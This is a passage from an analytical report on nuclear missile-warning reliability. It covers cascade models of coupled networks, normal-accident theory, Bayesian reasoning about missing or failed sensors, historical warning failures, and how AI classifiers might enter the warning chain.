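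3. The partners of those nodes in B stop too, which breaks links in B and cuts off more of its nodes.
4. The partners of the newly lost nodes in A stop, and the process repeats until no more nodes are cut off or no large cluster remains.

Let p be the share of nodes left after the initial damage, a the average number of links per node (its "degree"), and P the share still working at the end. For a single random network,

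P = p(1 − e^(−aP))

The expression in brackets is the probability that a node has at least one link to the large cluster. In a pair of networks with the same average degree, a node and its partner must both have such a link, so the expression is squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−aP))²

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When P is small, the expression in brackets is roughly aP. In a single network, halving a small cluster therefore halves the number of nodes it can keep connected, so even a very small cluster can sustain itself if p is just above 1/a. In the coupled pair, halving the cluster cuts that number to a quarter, so a small cluster keeps losing nodes until none are left.

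Buldyrev and colleagues found that the pair collapses when p falls below 2.4554/a. Just at that threshold, a share of 1.2564/a is still working. With an average degree of 4, a single network fragments when about 25 per cent of its nodes remain, while the pair does so at about 61 per cent. The single network's large cluster dwindles gradually to zero. The pair's cluster still contains about 31 per cent of the nodes at the threshold, and slightly more damage destroys it completely. Solving the two equations for other levels of damage gives these results:

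| Nodes left after the initial damage | Working in a single network | Working in each of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

With light damage, the coupled pair does almost as well as the single network, so a test that removed a fifth of the nodes would reveal little about what happens when two-fifths are gone.

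The collapse can also take many stages. If 60 per cent of nodes survive the initial damage, the equations predict that 53 per cent still work after one stage and 43 per cent after two. From the third stage to the eighth, each loss is smaller than the one before, so the system appears to be stabilising, and after ten stages 27 per cent of nodes still work. The losses then grow, and by the fifteenth stage no nodes work. Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, explain that at the critical point each failing node causes one further failure on average. Near that point, the damage can therefore continue for a long time at a fairly steady rate.

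A single network with a few large hubs (nodes with many links) and many poorly connected nodes withstands random failures well, because the hubs usually survive and hold it together. Coupling two such networks reverses this advantage. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node is cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links per node, coupled networks with more unevenly distributed links were more vulnerable to random failures.

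The model leaves out much of what happened in Ohio. Its links have no capacity, so a failed node never overloads its neighbours. *Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model* (2017) notes that networks can depend on each other in other ways, and directly models how load shifts. Buldyrev's version also has no operators, false information or repairs. It assumes total dependence, but a real control centre may have a generator that keeps it running for days.

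The threshold is also exact only for extremely large networks. Even in simulations with 128,000 nodes, some networks near the threshold survived and others collapsed. American nuclear command has a few hundred systems, which people designed and connected deliberately, so the 61 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for it. The model is better evidence that when two systems need each other, good performance after moderate damage does not show that they could withstand somewhat more.

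### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that there is so little slack between parts that a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

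In a complex system, small failures will sooner or later combine in ways nobody expected, and if the system is also tightly coupled, operators will not have enough time to understand what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though he accepted that they could be rare. He placed nuclear power plants and military early warning among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

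Perrow also thought that such systems need two contradictory kinds of management. People on the spot must be free to use their judgement when faults combine unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. Adding safeguards may not resolve this, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at Berkeley replied to Perrow by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described how these organisations shifted authority as conditions changed. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during busy flight operations decisions move to the people with the relevant skill, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Long training gives the crew a shared understanding of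 the work, so decisions made on deck are usually the ones the commanders would have wanted. If this is right, an organisation can combine central control with local judgement better than Perrow supposed.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This seemed a hard test for Perrow, since there had been no accidental nuclear war or nuclear explosion. But Sagan found many dangerous incidents in military records, some of which began with the safeguards themselves. In January 1968, for example, a B-52 monitoring the radar station at Thule caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles away. A bomber with a similar task had resolved the alarm of 1961. If the 1968 aircraft had hit the station, headquarters would have lost the radar and the means of checking on it at the same time.

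Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow more strongly. He also argued that military organisations learned less from these incidents than high-reliability theory would predict, because the people involved often had reasons to play them down. La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that the Berkeley group had only described some unusually careful organisations, and that Sagan had treated this description as a general promise of safety.

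The absence of a catastrophe does not settle which theory is right. Supporters of high-reliability theory can point out that the safeguards held every time, and supporters of Perrow can reply that a few decades is too short to judge a rare event. The near misses Sagan documented give researchers more evidence than a record of zero disasters would. But researchers need some way to tell how close each incident came to disaster, and supporters of the two theories disagree about that too.

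Perrow's two properties are also hard to measure. He admitted that he had placed systems on his chart by his own judgement and that no reliable measure existed. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins objected that the concepts were too poorly defined to test and that the theory explained only a small share of accidents. Without a measure they can apply before an accident, investigators may be tempted to call a system complex because it has had a confusing one.

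Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple in their interactions. Yet in the 2003 blackout, a stalled alarm program, a timer left off and some tall trees combined in a way that confused several control rooms. A supporter of high-reliability theory could instead point to the task force's findings about poor organisation at FirstEnergy, where operators worked in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and had no systematic briefing at shift changes. Both explanations fit the evidence, but neither theory provided an estimate beforehand of how likely the blackout was.

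Coupling also changed during the afternoon. The operators had 26 minutes between the first two line failures, but after Sammis-Star failed, the cascade took about seven minutes. Comparing the time people need to diagnose a particular fault with the time before it spreads would therefore be more useful than giving the whole grid a single label. An engineer can estimate both times before an accident. In missile warning, the missile's flight time sets a firm upper limit on the time before a fault spreads.

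### The shape of a nuclear command network

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (*Texas National Security Review*), Schneider (2026) considers how the structure of a nuclear network affects the danger from a cyberattack on it. She distinguishes three routes to nuclear use. In deliberate escalation, a state chooses to use nuclear weapons as part of its strategy. In inadvertent escalation, a conventional war leads to unplanned nuclear use, perhaps because one side mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. Accidental use happens without any decision to use the weapons, for instance after a misunderstood order.

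She relates these routes to whether the network relies on a few large hubs and whether nuclear and conventional forces share it.

| | A few large hubs with few links | Many small nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

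A separate network with few hubs gives an attacker a clear target and more confidence in the result, which could make a first strike more tempting. Sharing the network makes the effects of an attack harder to predict. Extra nodes and links make the network harder to disable, but also harder for its users to understand. Schneider expects such networks to produce accidents, which is close to Perrow's point about safeguards that add complexity.

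American missile warning once depended on a handful of satellites, so losing one was serious. It now uses many more sensors, but their data go to a few large processing centres. Disabling one sensor would probably do little harm, but disabling a centre could cut off data from many sensors at once. Judging the system's resilience by the number of sensors would miss this dependence. Buldyrev's model gives reason for similar caution about the power supplies and communications that the centres need.

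The centres that issue nuclear orders are deliberately few, which helps to prevent an unauthorised launch but makes the network easier to disable. Schneider recommends adding overlapping centres as the safer option, and defending the existing ones more heavily as the cheaper one. It is hard to prove beforehand that such a defence will hold.

Sharing a processing centre between nuclear and conventional forces is more dangerous than sharing one of many sensors, because the centre is a more attractive target even in a limited war.

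Schneider considers attacks on data both more likely and more dangerous than attacks that shut a centre down. Operators who discover that some of their information is false may stop trusting any of it, especially if they do not understand how the software produced it. A small corruption could then do as much damage as a large outage. In Ohio the operators made the opposite mistake and trusted a system that had stopped working. In both cases people lack a quick, independent way to check which information is still correct. AEP's readings could have given FirstEnergy such a check.

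Schneider derives her predictions from network theory and has not tested them against a set of nuclear crises. She also reports evidence of less danger. Studies of past cyber operations, war games and surveys mostly find that cyber operations do not make crises more violent, and people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms. But much of that research concerns crises in general, so it may not show how commanders would behave if they had only minutes to decide and had just learned that their warning data were unreliable.

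## What a warning means when sensors are missing

A commander whose radar is out of service still has to judge how much weight to give the other sensors' reports. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much the missing radar matters. The numbers here are illustrative, because governments keep the real error rates secret and nobody can measure how likely a nuclear attack is at a given moment.

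### Confirming or dismissing an alert

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of one in five. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence during an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it when there is no attack. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and does not change the estimated probability of an attack.

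Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 100,000 before any report arrives. A satellite and a radar each detect 99 per cent of attacks, and each gives a false alert 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. An alert from either sensor has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.001, or 990. Silence from a working sensor has a ratio of 0.01/0.999, or about 0.01.

A satellite alert alone raises the odds to 990 to 100,000, which is a probability of about 1 per cent. If the radar independently reports an attack too, the odds rise another 990 times and the probability reaches about 91 per cent. If the radar is working and sees nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000. Counting cases gives the same results. For 1,000 occasions with an attack and 100 million without one, the sensors would produce:

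| Reports | Attack | No attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alert, radar not yet consulted | 990 | 100,000 | About 1% |
| Satellite alert and radar alert | 980 | 100 | About 91% |
| Satellite alert, radar working but silent | 10 | 99,900 | About 1 in 10,000 |

If the radar is out of service, the probability stays at 1 per cent, and staff can neither confirm the alert nor dismiss it. In this example, a working radar helps mainly by ruling attacks out, since it eliminates 99,900 of the 100,000 false alerts, although a second sensor is usually described as a way to confirm an attack.

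In September 1983, light from the setting sun triggered a false alarm in the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The duty officer recognised it as false. In *EKS*, a study of Russia's satellite warning system, Hendrickx says he thinks the officer's superiors could well have called off the alarm even if the officer had not, because the ground radars had no data to support it. If the radars had been down, the lack of radar data would not have been a reason to call off the alarm.

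The probability that a warning is real also depends on how likely an attack was before the warning arrived. RAND, an American research institute, treats changing tension between the United States and Russia as an important factor in all its scenarios for accidental nuclear use. If a crisis raises the odds of an attack to 1 to 1,000 before any report arrives, one unconfirmed satellite alert raises the probability to about 50 per cent, even though the sensors are no better than before.

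Sensors can also be partly working, or in a condition that nobody is sure of. The same arithmetic covers those cases:

| Radar's condition after a satellite alert | Probability of attack in calm times | Probability of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an attack too | 91% | 99.9% |
| Out of service | 1% | 50% |
| Silent, with a quarter of the area outside its view | 0.25% | 20% |
| Silent, with a 10% chance that it has failed unnoticed | 0.1% | 10% |
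| Silent and certainly working | 0.01% | 1% |

A radar with a gap of that size would still be graded green. If it reported nothing in a crisis, the chance of attack would still be 20 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a radar with full coverage. Even a modest suspicion that the radar has frozen, as the alarm software did in Ohio in 2003, makes the absence of a warning much less reassuring.

The 20 per cent figure assumes that an attack is equally likely to come from any part of the area, which is optimistic if the attacker knows where the gap is. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) describes a Soviet weapon of the 1960s that could approach the United States over Antarctica, avoiding radars that faced north. According to Stein, Russia has revived the idea with its Sarmat missile, which it tested in May 2026. A working north-facing radar would not detect a missile on that route, so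 the lack of a radar detection would be poor evidence that the satellite warning was false.

### How far to trust the figures

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck applied Bayesian reasoning to American nuclear warning in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*. They treat a probability as a degree of belief and allow for sensors that miss attacks or raise false alarms. They also point out that the evidence behind the probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy". An analyst is therefore uncertain about both the attack and the error rates, and has to decide how much uncertainty about the error rates should affect a leader who might start a nuclear war by accident.

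That second uncertainty matters greatly in the example. If each sensor's true false-alert rate is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the probability of an attack after two alerts in calm times is about 9 per cent instead of 91 per cent. The result is almost the same if the 0.1 per cent figure is right but a tenth of each sensor's false alerts come from causes that affect both sensors. A warning staff could make either mistake without noticing, because attacks and double false alerts are both too rare to leave a useful record.

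A real but harmless rocket can trigger false alarms from both radar and infrared satellites. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of a Norwegian scientific rocket that was mistaken on Russian radar for a missile from an American submarine in 1995. The radar data were accurate, but the interpretation was wrong. An infrared satellite might not have corrected the mistake, because it could also have detected the launch. Combining radar and infrared sensors therefore protects much better against false alarms from sunlight and radio noise than against those from harmless rockets.

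*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* presents a later Bayesian model that allows signals to be correlated. It also models an analyst's decision to alert a leader now or wait to learn more. That choice is harder with a radar missing, because waiting is useful only if another sensor is likely to provide the answer in time.

Given these difficulties, the arithmetic is more useful for comparing situations than for giving a president a figure such as a 50 per cent chance of attack. It can show which missing fact would change the answer most, even when the answer is uncertain.

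### When the outage is itself evidence

The calculation so far assumes that the radar's absence is unrelated to whether an attack is under way. That is reasonable if the radar is down for a repair planned months earlier, but an attacker has good reason to blind the other side's sensors first. Stein writes that Soviet and Russian planners have seen destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war.

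Suppose the radar is out of service 0.5 per cent of the time in peacetime, or slightly less than two days a year, and that it would be out in half of all nuclear attacks. An unexplained outage is then 100 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. Multiplying the odds by 100 raises the probability of an attack from 1 per cent, based on a single satellite alert, to about 50 per cent. The outage removes the means of checking the alert and makes the alert more believable.

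The order of events does not change the result. If the radar goes down first, the outage alone raises the odds of an attack from 1:100,000 to 1:1,000, the same odds the example assumed in a crisis. A satellite alert then raises the probability to 50 per cent.

Knowing the cause of an outage is therefore very valuable. If staff can establish that a technician switched off the radar for planned work, the ratio drops to about 1 and the probability returns to 1 per cent, unless an enemy knew about the work and timed an attack to match it. A clear, up-to-date record of repairs could be as useful in those few minutes as another sensor.

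Multiplying by 100 also assumes that the alert and the outage have separate innocent explanations. Solar activity might cause both, by interfering with radar signals while aurora or glare gives an infrared sensor false readings. Someone who treated the alert and the outage as unrelated would then count one cause as two pieces of evidence for an attack.

In a conventional war, radars go out of service for many more reasons. If ordinary strikes and heavy use keep the radar out a quarter of the time, and it would still be out in half of nuclear attacks, the ratio falls from 100 to 2. But a war also raises the odds of a nuclear attack before any report arrives. With wartime odds of 1 to 1,000, the outcome depends on which ratio the commander uses:

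| How a wartime commander treats the outage | Probability of attack with no alert | Probability of attack with a satellite alert |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (ratio of 1) | 0.1% | 50% |
| Allows for ordinary wartime damage (ratio of 2) | 0.2% | 66% |
| Judges it as in peacetime (ratio of 100) | 9% | 99% |

The wartime situation is no safer than the peacetime one despite the smaller ratio, since 66 per cent is still more than 50. But the ratio does show how much damage a habit formed in peacetime could do, because a commander who judged the outage by peacetime standards would go from serious doubt to near certainty.

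### Acton's "misinterpreted warning"

In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described a mistake he calls misinterpreted warning. Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces, including their sensors and communications. Misinterpreted warning occurs when one side attacks, for conventional reasons, a sensor that serves both kinds of forces, and the other side expects a nuclear strike to follow.

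According to a Carnegie Endowment (2018) commentary, an attack on warning sensors would once have been good evidence that an enemy was preparing for nuclear war, because an enemy would have had no other reason to attack sensors with only a nuclear purpose. Most of the important sensors now have other uses, so the same inference could now be mistaken. The United States openly says that its warning satellites and radars also trigger defences against conventional missiles, and Russian warning radars also track objects in space, according to the commentary.

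*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) gives an example in which the United States, during a war with Russia, wrongly concludes that its warning system is under cyberattack. American missile defences use data from that system, so officials infer that Moscow wants to weaken the defences before launching nuclear weapons. American policy at the time explicitly kept open the option of using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command systems. Even if the president only threatened to use them, the threat could make the crisis worse.

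Acton argues that in a crisis, a state that already fears cyberattack is likely to put the worst interpretation on ambiguous signs. It may blame an enemy for a fault caused by bad design or old parts, and the operators may be especially tempted to do so if they would otherwise have to take responsibility themselves. He adds that a state may believe a skilled attacker could hide an intrusion completely, in which case its officials would get little comfort from finding no sign of one. In terms of the arithmetic, they would keep the ratio above 1 even after an engineer had found an ordinary fault.

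*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for non-nuclear strikes that damage nuclear command as a side effect. Acton expects new weapons to create more reasons for such strikes. For example, warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect long-range hypersonic gliders, so an enemy who deployed non-nuclear gliders would have a conventional motive to attack the satellites. More reasons for such strikes would have opposing effects on the risk. Losing a sensor would be weaker evidence of nuclear attack, because the loss would have more explanations other than nuclear attack, but losses would be more common and would occur in wars, when leaders are already afraid.

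Whether entanglement raises the overall risk depends on how well leaders adjust. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have ordered a nuclear strike after misreading damage to its sensors, so Acton bases his argument on military doctrine, incentives and the known uses of the equipment. His argument makes such a mistake plausible but doesn't show how likely it is. Known cases of sensor loss give some idea of what leaders would have to interpret.

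### How warning sensors have failed

On 23 May 1967, the largest solar radio burst recorded in the twentieth century interfered with all three radars of the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, describes how officers mistook the interference for jamming, which commanders regarded as a potential act of war. The Air Force prepared additional aircraft for take-off.

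NORAD happened to have a solar forecasting centre, which had begun in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer. Its staff reported the solar flare, NORAD learned that all three radars were in sunlight, and the bombers stayed on the ground. The American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) adds that the apparent jamming faded along with the sun's radio emissions. According to National Geographic, the diagnosis took about ten minutes.

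As with the lines that failed together in 1961, several simultaneous failures had looked like enemy action because their shared cause was hidden. Once the forecasters identified that cause, the outage became much weaker evidence of an attack, even though they had not repaired a radar or added a sensor.

The storm also disrupted radio communications, and Knipp and colleagues argue that recalling bombers once they were in the air would have been difficult or impossible. Crews were trained to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall. The same storm might therefore have both created the false impression of an attack and prevented commanders from recalling bombers launched in response.

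Much of this account comes from the memories of retired officers who worked on the forecasts, some of whom helped write the paper. An Air Force history quoted in the paper mentions a "near incident" but doesn't describe it. The paper is good evidence that the sun disrupted the radars, but weaker evidence of how close the bombers came to taking off.

Solar interference can also make a radar show something that is not there. Knipp and colleagues cite an Air Force record from July 2002, in which a radar site reported "multiple inbounds" during solar radio bursts. Military forecasters had already warned about the flare.

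The B-52 that crashed near Thule in January 1968 was secretly monitoring the warning radar there, according to the National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”*. If it had hit the station, an officer who considered the bomber an independent check on the radar would have taken the loss of both as two signs of an attack, when a single accident had caused them. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the bomber carried four nuclear bombs, and the United States ended its airborne alert flights the next day.

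More recent damage has come from conventional war. Ukrainian drones attacked Russia's Armavir radar station on 23 May 2024 and appear to have damaged both of its early-warning radars. As of August 2026, it was not publicly known whether they were operating again. Another warning radar, at Orsk, was also reportedly attacked three days after the Armavir attack, but it is unclear whether the site was damaged.

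Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the damage its drones did to Russian radar was poor evidence that a nuclear strike would follow. Russia could have suspected that a nuclear-armed supporter of Ukraine had chosen the targets, but it did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that leaders can discount the loss of a radar when they know who attacked it and what kind of war they are in. They might find that harder if the attacker had its own nuclear weapons.

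Losing a single radar can matter even when the rest of the network survives. *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, points out that the loss leaves fewer ways to check whether a track is false, at a time when leaders may have only minutes. TWZ had raised the same concern after the Armavir attack.

The article is mainly about the war that began in 2026 when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran struck a large American-made warning radar in Qatar, an AN/FPS-132 with three faces and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. The published accounts disagree on several basic facts:

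| Question | Accounts |
|---|---|
| When did the strike happen? | TWZ gives the first day of the war, and Ynet the same Saturday, 28 February. The Aviationist (2026), writing in April, places it "last month". |
| What hit the radar? | Iran said a missile. Ynet reports that it was probably a drone. |
| How bad was the damage? | TWZ reports damage to at least one face and a possible fire. Ynet quotes an analyst who said the radar was not completely disabled. |
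| Whose radar is it? | Ynet says the US Space Force operates it. The Aviationist says Qatar bought and owns it. |

Photographs published in April showed burnt components and wiring, but The Aviationist could not tell from them whether the radar still worked in some limited way. Officials had made no statement about the damage. American commanders presumably knew much more, but other governments trying to judge the state of the network may have had little information beyond these reports.

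The radar in Qatar is a regional sensor. The American radars that watch for an attack on North America are elsewhere, so its loss would not have left the president without radar confirmation of a strategic attack. Ynet reports that the damage shortened the warning of missiles fired at Israel and Jordan, but that radars on American destroyers in the Gulf made up for this. The damage was a greater problem for missile defences in Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. Iran also had an ordinary military reason for the strike, since damaging a radar makes missiles harder to intercept. The case illustrates why an outage is weaker evidence of nuclear attack during a conventional war.

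### Russia's satellites

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a sensor has failed. Russia's newest warning satellites, called Tundra, carry infrared telescopes on long, elliptical orbits that need regular corrections. Three seemed to be operating in March 2025. In December, Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, concluded from orbital data that perhaps only one still worked. Two of the three appeared to have stopped making corrections, and the third was overdue for one.

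Other analysts questioned this, and in January 2026 Podvig accepted that he might have been too quick to conclude that the satellites had failed. Missed orbit corrections had been a reliable sign of failure in the older Soviet satellites, which had to hold precise positions because they looked for missiles against the blackness of space. Tundra satellites can apparently see a launch against the Earth, so they have more freedom to drift. The satellite tracker Jonathan McDowell pointed out that the orbits of the four newest had hardly shifted relative to the ground. Another tracker, Scott Tilley, found that all four had begun moving west at about the same time, as they would in a planned manoeuvre. He also picked up radio signals consistent with normal operation.

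Podvig partly withdrew his concern, but he still thought that the missing corrections might mean something was wrong and that the tracks did not look quite healthy. The disagreement was about a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a failed satellite is to miss corrections than a working one. If a working satellite can safely do without corrections, missing them is only weak evidence of failure. Podvig had based his first estimate on an older design.

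He had also cautioned that losing the satellites would not necessarily be alarming, because Russia relies on them less than the United States does on its own. Russian commanders may have more practice judging radar reports without satellite support. But without satellites, the radars would have to provide both the first alert and any confirmation, and they cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. Confirmation would come later, and from sensors that could share the same errors.

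### Overlap, new satellites and rules for missing sensors

Overlapping sensors can undo much of the harm of losing one. In the calm-weather example, a satellite alert has a 1 per cent chance of being real when the radar is missing. If a second radar covers the same path, that chance rises to 91 per cent when the radar also detects an attack and falls to 1 in 10,000 when it doesn't. This assumes that the second radar is as good as the first and does not share the satellite's errors.

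The American warning system has had less redundancy than its importance might suggest. Acton writes that cost-cutting since the Cold War has reduced spare capacity in American nuclear command. In 2018, War on the Rocks reported that the United States would rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack once it retired older ones, with a handful of ground-based systems as backup. According to the Carnegie Endowment, General William Shelton, then head of US Air Force Space Command, acknowledged in 2014 that losing one warning satellite could end continuous coverage of all possible launches.

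The United States has started adding larger groups of smaller satellites. According to TWZ, older warning satellites detect launches but do not follow a missile through its whole flight, while the new ones should track it during the middle of its flight. The change could help operators dismiss false alerts and make the network harder to disable. Sunlight on a cloud may briefly look like a launch, but it is unlikely to keep moving along a missile's path for several minutes.

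Having many satellites protects best against losing them one at a time. Stein reports that Russia is working on nuclear weapons that could destroy many satellites in low orbit at once, partly in response to American plans for missile defence in space. A single explosion could then make the whole layer fail. Losing so many satellites at once would also be much stronger evidence of a nuclear attack than losing one, since ordinary faults could hardly explain it.

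Procedures can reduce the danger without new equipment. The American warning instruction that Hayes analysed requires reports on system outages and provides backup modes for a catastrophic failure. Under the instruction, the parts of the system built to survive a nuclear war should lose performance in a "predictable and graceful" way. If a commander and staff know what is missing and how much worse the remaining data are, they can lower their confidence in a report accordingly.

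A badly designed rule for combining warnings could let one sensor's false alarm lead to a high-confidence assessment of an attack. According to Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence during the Cold War. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair warned that rising tension and a false alarm from one sensor could together have convinced NORAD that a Soviet attack was under way.

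In the example, high tension and one satellite alert give a probability of about 50 per cent if the radar is out, but only about 1 per cent if the radar is working and detects nothing. A rule that counts sources and requires any two positive signs wrongly treats both situations as high confidence, because it ignores the working radar's failure to detect anything and counts tension as another observation of the missile.

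A safer rule would be to record an alert as unconfirmed whenever the second type of sensor was unavailable, however tense the situation. Commanders would still pass the alert to the president, along with the reason for the outage if they knew it. This would keep people from mistaking a doubtful alert for a firm one when a radar was missing.

The rule has a drawback, because real attacks may also begin with a radar out of service. If half of them did, as the example assumes, the rule would prevent high confidence in the warning in half of real attacks until other evidence arrived. How serious this delay is depends on how the state plans to respond to a warning. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté‐Cornell and Neu, 1985) compared four policies for responding to a missile attack, including one of waiting for impact, and argued that the choice should depend partly on how reliable the warning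 information is. The delay would matter least to a state that planned to wait for impact.

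## What AI adds to the warning chain, and how it errs

Computers have helped to interpret missile warnings since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) gives early American examples. (Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, is not the Hayes who analysed the warning instruction.) The air-defence network of the 1950s used large computers to process radar data and track aircraft. The first missile-warning radars filtered cluttered echoes automatically, and by the 1970s warning satellites relied on software to recognise the infrared signature of a rocket plume.

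"Artificial intelligence" now mostly means machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from many examples. This helps when nobody can write down exactly how a missile plume differs from a glint of sunlight, but it also makes individual mistakes hard to explain.

Nuclear warning could use at least two types of machine learning. A classifier labels sensor data as, for example, "missile" or "sunlight". A language model produces text, so it could summarise intelligence or suggest responses. Classifiers would probably work close to the sensors and language models closer to the decision. Much of the public research on how AI behaves in nuclear crises concerns language models, so it provides little evidence about how well a classifier would label radar data.

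### What is in use and what is only proposed

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He mentioned "opportunities" to bring AI into the nuclear systems architecture and promised that humans would keep authority over it. His wording suggests that much of this was still planned. In August 2026 his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. He listed the two as parallel tasks, so his remarks do not establish that nuclear command already uses AI.

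Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, outside observers who wrote a 2024 article on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, including AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. It used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

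Together with Hays's account, these statements give a rough picture of the American position:

| Stage | What is publicly known | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | Automatic filtering and plume recognition for decades; no public account of how much now relies on machine learning | Historical record |
| Sensor fusion | Exploratory work on telling threats from space debris and solar reflections; missile-defence experiments on tracking in clutter | Official publications that Hays cites |
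| Intelligence analysis | In use for conventional operations | Official announcements; Scharre and Depp |
| Planning | In use for conventional operations; a possibility for nuclear planning | Scharre and Depp; Hays's proposals |
| Decision support in a nuclear crisis | Proposals for software that simulates an enemy's reactions and points out options | Hays's proposals |
| Network defence | Work under way on NC3 cybersecurity | Scharre and Depp |

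AI could also reach nuclear warning through conventional systems. A Pentagon programme called CJADC2 aims to connect sensors and command posts across all the armed services and use AI to combine their data. Hays describes it as focused on conventional operations, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), one of the five lines of effort in the strategy behind it is to integrate NC3. If nuclear commanders start receiving tracks from that network, they may come to depend on AI without anyone having decided to put it into nuclear command.

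*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises still allow AI at every earlier stage.

The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This makes a large, open Chinese programme for AI in nuclear decisions unlikely. But a secret programme might leave no public request, and a contract for software that analyses radar data might not mention nuclear decisions.

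### The case for using it

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent nuclear escalation, provided people understand the risks better. The most direct benefit would be fewer false alerts. In the earlier example, a satellite gave a false alert on 0.1 per cent of occasions without an attack. Suppose a classifier removed nine-tenths of these false alerts without missing any more real attacks. Over 100 million occasions without an attack, the staff would receive 10,000 false alerts instead of 100,000. In calm times, the chance that a single unconfirmed alert was real would rise from about 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

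A classifier that removes nine-tenths of false alerts would help most when a radar was out of service, because staff would face fewer alerts that they could neither confirm nor dismiss. It would also make each remaining alert more persuasive. With the crisis odds of 1 to 1,000, one unconfirmed satellite alert would mean a 91 per cent chance of attack instead of 50 per cent. The higher figure is correct only if the classifier still removes nine-tenths of false alerts during a crisis. If it performs no better than the old system then, commanders will see a 91 per cent chance of attack when the correct figure is still 50 per cent.

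AI could also detect faulty sensors. A warning radar regularly picks up satellites whose orbits are known, so software can predict what a working radar should report and raise an alarm when the expected objects don't appear. FirstEnergy had no such check on its frozen chart recorders in 2003.

Software that checks sensors for faults could bring a large benefit. In the earlier crisis example, the probability of attack was about 10 per cent after a satellite alert when the radar detected nothing but had a 10 per cent chance of having failed unnoticed. If software reduced the chance of an unnoticed failure to 1 per cent, the probability of attack would fall to about 2 per cent. Much of this checking would not need machine learning, since a simple rule can detect a measurement that has stopped changing. Machine learning would be more useful for gradual faults, such as a slow loss of sensitivity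 in one direction.

The third argument is that AI could give the president more time to decide. If staff need ten minutes to check whether a radar is working and software needs one, the president could gain nine minutes. Hays also suggests that software could reroute messages around damaged links faster than operators could, and that language tools could reduce delays and errors as information passes between people and machines.

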